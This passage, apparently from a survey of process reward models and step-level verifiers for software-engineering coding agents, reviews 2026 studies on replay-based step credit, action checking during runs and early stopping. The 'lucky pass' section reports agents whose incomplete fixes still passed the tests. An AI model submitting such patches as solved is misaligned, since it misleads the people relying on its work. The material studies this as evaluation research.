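The time saving is substantial, but the lead of 1.3 points over complete runs amounts to only six or seven issues. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the lead was 0.5 points. Han and colleagues do not name the selector that chose among the complete runs, so a strong outcome scorer such as SWE-RM might have put the complete runs ahead.

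The rubric score also helped in training, where adding it to test results raised the success rate from 61.1% to 63.5% for the larger agent and from 36.2% to 38.9% for the smaller one. The reward formula keeps every passing run above every failing run, whatever their rubric scores.

#### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, measure what an action was worth by trying another one. The method works in four steps:

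1. The agent completes a run, and the hidden tests give it a result of 1 or 0.
2. The system picks up to four actions about which the agent was uncertain, preferring edits and shell commands to reading files.
3. For each of these, it restores the project to its state before the action, makes the agent choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end.
4. The action's credit in training is the result of the original run minus the result of the replay.

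An edit gets a credit of +1 if the original run passed and the replay failed, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both had the same result. This is true step-level credit, but it is noisy. Suppose the original action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time. The expected credit is 0.2, but a single comparison gives +1 with probability 36%, 0 with probability 48% and −1 with probability 16%.

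A 14-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified. An agent trained on test results alone for the same 40 hours on the same hardware solved 36.7%, so the 5-point gain already accounts for the compute spent on replays, which was 133 of the 321 chip-hours. In a smaller experiment, the advantage shrank when replays took twice as much compute and disappeared when they took four times as much.

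Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from step credit or only from the extra runs. A control method used the same replays but trained on the better of the two complete runs. With equal computation, it reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for step credit and 33.3% for test results alone. This is some of the best evidence that step information helps train a coding agent. Training also raised pass@8 from 53.8% to 57.7%, so more tasks had at least one correct patch among eight samples for a later selector to choose.

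The method does not produce a scorer that could choose among new patches, and running replays to choose among them would require tests that a user does not have. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with a trained pass-or-fail scorer. Their version of SWE-TRACE reached 39.1%, and combining it with the method reached 44.9%.

#### Other training rewards

*SWE-MILE* (2026) also rewards individual steps, based on the share of relevant files the agent has found and the share of failing tests its changes have fixed so far. Computing these rewards requires knowing the correct fix and its tests, so they too are available only in training.

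*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more information from failed runs without using a PRM to score individual steps. The agent's own model compares whole failed runs, using the official fix as a reference, and rewards those that made more progress. This raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's average success rate from 32.1% to 34.7%.

### Checking actions during a run

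*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing step-level and whole-run selection. Its 4-billion-parameter scorer rates the agent's next action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the scorer picks the best. A larger model produced the scorer's roughly 30,000 training labels after seeing what each action did in the environment.

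Zou and colleagues tested two agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Costs are relative to one ordinary run and exclude the small scorer.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Agent's model chooses among three complete runs | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
| Agent's model checks every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
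| Untrained small model checks every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Untrained small model checks selected steps | 76.93% | 1.20 | 73.60% | 1.17 |
| Trained small model checks selected steps | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three complete runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

The trained scorer intervened at fewer than 4% of steps, and it matched or beat choosing among complete runs at about a third of the cost or less. Most of the gain did not depend on training, since the untrained version gained 1.46 of the 1.73 points with MiniMax and 1.00 of the 1.67 with DeepSeek. The gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, and Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 tasks.

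The whole-run selector in this comparison was the agent's own model, which had not been trained to choose among runs. With MiniMax, it recovered only 6% of the available gain. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-placed checks can use fewer resources than having a weak selector choose among complete runs, but it does not show that a PRM beats a trained outcome scorer.

SWE-bench Verified can still measure improvements in agents at this level, but almost none in the strongest models, which reach 97% in Vals AI's tests.

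### Patches that pass after a poor process

Coding agents sometimes reach a passing patch through a poor process, which Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call a lucky pass. In *AGENTLENS*, they found that 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks were lucky passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

The method combines other passing runs on the same task into a map of known solutions. It then scores each run by how much of the map it covers and how sensibly it moves between exploring, editing and checking. The 122 lucky passes fall into five groups:

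| Type | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Small change without any checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

Most of these groups should not count against a candidate patch. A patch found by trial and error can be as good as one found directly, and the 15 unusual approaches show that the score can mark original work as disordered. The exception is the incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passing runs, because here the process may reveal a fault that the tests missed.

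The process score separated passing from failing runs with an AUC of 0.766. Sahoo and colleagues did not use it to select patches or compare it with a learned outcome scorer. Scoring a run requires several passing runs on the same task, so the method could not help with a new, unsolved issue. More than half of the failing runs stayed close to the known solutions, which suggests that many failures come from a small error late in an otherwise reasonable process.

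### Whether agents need step scores

Step scoring can help more with agents than with short programs, because agents' runs are long and an early mistake can waste many later actions. Stopping a failing run saves the money that would be spent generating more text and the time that further actions would take in the environment.

Stopping failing runs early saves more computation when the agent fails more often. Suppose a perfect scorer identifies every failing run halfway through, and failing runs are as long as successful ones. Stopping them then would save 33% of the computation for an agent that solves 34% of issues, 12% for one that solves 76%, and 1.5% for one that solves 97%. The saved computation could be used for new attempts, but a real scorer would also stop some runs that would have succeeded.

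A step scorer has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long run, and MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 46 steps per run. Agents also try commands to see whether they work, then read the errors and correct them.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found this problem in agents that analyse data. An agent might guess a column's name, get an error and then look up the right name. Existing PRMs penalised such steps even in runs that ended with the right answer. They also missed silent errors, where the code ran without an error message but did the wrong thing. The PRMs did no better than a majority vote when used for best-of-N selection.

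Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM that can run its own checks and tell correctable errors from fatal ones. It improved best-of-N results by 7.21% on one data-analysis benchmark and 11.28% on another. Repository work involves similar exploration, so a PRM for it would probably need both abilities.

In a preliminary test with MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues checked only closeout steps, where the agent wraps up its work. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost of an ordinary run, compared with 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost when every step was checked. By closeout, most of the exploration is over and there is a patch to test, so a developer with a limited budget should put the first check there.
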